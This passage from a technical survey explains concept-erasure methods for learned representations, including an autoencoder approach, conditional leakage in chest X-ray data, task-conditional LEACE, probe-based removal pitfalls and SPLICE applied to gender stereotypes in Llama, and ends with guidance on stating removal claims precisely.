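In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, described a simpler method that aims for this limit. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns a representation X into a code Z and a decoder rebuilds X. Here the decoder also receives the attribute A, so the encoder doesn't need to store it in Z. Training minimises

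(average squared rebuilding error) + λ · HSIC(Z, A),

and engineers then use Z as the edited representation. In the four-point example, Z can simply be x. If the code for the group is 1 or −1, the decoder recovers y by multiplying x by that code.

If Z is independent of A, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A).

When the decoder rebuilds X perfectly from Z and A, the last term is zero. Z then keeps H(X | A) bits, the most that any representation independent of A can keep.

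This guarantee requires the rebuilding to be perfect and Z to be independent of A in the whole population, not just in the training sample. The theory also assumes that everything the edit should preserve is independent of the attribute, because otherwise keeping all of it would reveal something about the attribute. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not meet the ideal conditions. In the biographies, profession is correlated with gender, so the evidence that the method works there comes from tests and not from the theorem.

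Those tests went well. The table compares the method with Obliviator at similar levels of gender removal. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Source of the representations | Gender probe | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

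The ranges cover versions of Obliviator with and without profession labels, but the autoencoder never used those labels. For every method, Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs, so a single run might do worse. Removal was also well short of complete on Llama, where the gender probe still scored more than nine points above guessing.

To test what happens when the independence assumption fails, the researchers generated synthetic data in which an attribute with four values depended increasingly on one of three hidden numbers. A probe for the attribute stayed near chance however strong the dependence was. The code lost information about the number tied to the attribute, but the other two remained almost fully recoverable. This loss is acceptable unless the task depends on that number.

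### A code that hides the group until someone knows the task label

Suppose a recipient of the four-point data gets x and also knows the task label y, which came with the data. The recipient can multiply x by y to learn everyone's group, even though the edited representation is independent of the group.

He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, which is the information a representation reveals about the attribute among people with the same task label. It differs from fundamental leakage, which comes from the label itself.

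When the task and the attribute are correlated, hiding the attribute overall can cause conditional leakage. In the hospital example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide is a chest tube. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 of 100 patients without a tube. The table shows two possible sets of average scores from a linear predictor of collapsed lungs.

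| Patients | Number | Tube hidden within each diagnosis | Tube hidden overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 80 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| No collapse, tube | 20 | 0 | −0.6 |
| No collapse, no tube | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average with a tube | 100 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average without a tube | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the third column, someone who knows the diagnosis learns nothing about the tube from the score. But patients with a tube have higher scores on average, because more of them have a collapsed lung, so the score isn't linearly guarded overall. In the fourth column, lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.6 makes the averages equal. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can now use the score to tell whether the patient had a tube.

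More generally, let d be how much higher the average score is for ill patients than for healthy ones, assumed to be the same with and without a tube. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of patients with and without a tube who are ill. Making the average score equal for patients with and without a tube shifts the scores of those with a tube by −(π₁ − π₀)d relative to the others. The shift is zero only if the illness and the tube are unrelated (π₁ = π₀) or the score doesn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones on average (d = 0).

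The shift also makes the diagnosis less accurate. Most ill patients have a tube and most healthy ones don't, and the shift reduces the gap between these two groups from 1 to 0.4.

The conflict remains even with stronger erasure. He et al. prove that if a representation is fully independent of a correlated attribute but still informative about the task, it must reveal something about the attribute to anyone who knows the task label. This result applies to Obliviator and the autoencoder even when they work perfectly.

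### Chest tubes and celebrity photographs

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. About 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts a tube with an AUC of 0.886.

The proposed fix, task-conditional LEACE, removes the average difference between patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis. For a yes-or-no task, this means removing at most two directions. The hospital needs tube and diagnosis labels to fit the edit, but not to apply it. The edit does not remove the overall difference between the two groups that comes from the diagnosis itself.

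The table gives AUCs on new patients, using representations from a network called RAD-DINO.

| What is predicted | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

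LEACE would have passed two common audits. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, and an attacker who didn't know the diagnosis reached only 0.804 on new patients, less than the diagnosis alone would give. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUC of 0.771. Auditing all patients together would also have made task-conditional LEACE look leakier than LEACE, although the two edits leaked about equally within each diagnosis.

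The fix therefore recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that linear predictors had lost under LEACE, without adding conditional leakage. It didn't stop neural networks from detecting tubes. Another edit, which earlier researchers had proposed for medical images, made tubes easier to detect, raising a neural network's AUC for tubes within each diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no edit.

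The photographs gave weaker support for task-conditional LEACE, because most of the 85 pairs were only slightly correlated. LEACE left at least 91% of the conditional leakage, whichever network produced the representations. In the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the accuracy loss that comes from comparing people across groups. In the least correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, and over all pairs the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The strong result comes from a single medical pair with few patients who had a tube but no collapsed lung, so a hospital with a different task should test the method again.

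### When a probe chooses what to remove

Methods that use a probe to decide what to remove also have problems when the task and the attribute are correlated. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed that such methods can make a fair classifier unfair.

Suppose a representation has one number p for profession and one number g for gender, and a classifier uses only the sign of p. A probe for gender should use only g. But if profession and gender are correlated, the probe may use both, for example by computing 0.6p + 0.8g. Removing that direction turns p into 0.64p − 0.48g. Before the removal, two people with p = 0.5 got the same label. If g is 1 for one and −1 for the other, their new values are −0.16 and 0.80, so they now get opposite labels because of their gender.

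Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen with probes trained to leave the widest possible margin between groups, even when g alone separates the genders perfectly. If p is correlated with gender among the hardest cases, giving p some weight widens the margin.

They then applied iterative nullspace projection to classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted concept, so a good method should have changed nothing. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept to remove was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever the task and the concept were correlated, this classifier fell to chance accuracy. Two classifiers for tweets fell below 60% accuracy. Stopping the removal early could also increase reliance on the concept. In a test with artificial text, when task accuracy began to drop, changing the concept shifted the classifier's predicted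 probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Adversarial training also made a classifier that had not used the concept start using it.

These results weaken the test that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, which removes an attribute and checks whether accuracy drops. Accuracy may drop because the removal damaged features the task needs, rather than because the model was using the attribute. Comparing the drop with the effect of removing random directions doesn't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap much with those features.

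LEACE partly addresses the critique because it uses group averages instead of a probe and doesn't keep deleting directions. But if profession is correlated with gender, the group averages also differ in p, so LEACE can mix the two numbers as well. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a method that equalises the group averages while also leaving the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged.

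They tested SPLICE by having a Llama model continue sentences about people in various professions, such as "the plumber wanted that". They wanted the model to stop assuming that plumbers are men but still know that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's score for male stereotypes multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. After either LEACE or SPLICE, the figure was between 0.7 and 0.9, close to 1, which would mean no effect. The same rise in a score for factual gender multiplied the odds by 15.7 in the original model, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE therefore preserved the factual knowledge but strengthened its effect. The method sometimes fails when engineers apply it to a model's middle layers.

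Holstege and colleagues also proved that this advantage disappears if engineers retrain a linear classifier on the edited representations without penalizing large weights. SPLICE and LEACE then lead to identical predictions, because both remove the same direction. The choice between them matters when the classifier stays fixed, as in a finished language model, or when training includes such a penalty. SPLICE doesn't resolve the conflict over chest tubes, because it keeps the linear signal for the task and so must leave some conditional leakage.

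Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that a removal method doesn't make a classifier use the unwanted concept when it didn't before. They also suggest that people who want fair decisions put requirements on the predictions, because such requirements are easier to define and interpret than requirements on representations.

### What a removal claim should specify

A company that says it has removed race from its representations should say exactly which attribute it removed and how it labelled people. In the tweets, "race" meant a label based on dialect, so hiding that label doesn't show that the writer's actual race is hidden. The claim also doesn't cover other attributes, which may still leak, as they did when Stadler and colleagues censored face attributes one at a time.

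The claim should also specify the kinds of predictor it covers. Akbari and colleagues found that neural-network probes predicted gender only at chance on one edited set of biographies, while a support vector machine, another standard classifier, recovered it about 80% of the time. The neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine once the representations were compressed, so the first probes had failed because they were hard to train.

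An attacker may also know the edit and be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested this with edits designed to steer a language model away from toxic text. After one such edit, a probe could tell whether the original prompt was toxic 71% of the time, and 85% of the time after they reversed the edit mathematically. Their own method compresses the representation and cannot be reversed exactly.

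How well the erasure works also depends on whether it was fitted on the same patients. When He and colleagues fitted task-conditional LEACE on the same chest X-ray representations that the hospital would release, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis had an AUC of about 0.5, roughly chance. For new patients, the AUC was 0.62.

Finally, anyone claiming that information has been removed should state whether the attacker knows the task label. For task-conditional LEACE, they could accurately claim that, in the data used to fit the edit, no linear predictor can detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital that wants to share representations of new patients, or to prevent neural networks from detecting the tube, would need further protection, such as limits on who can obtain the representations.
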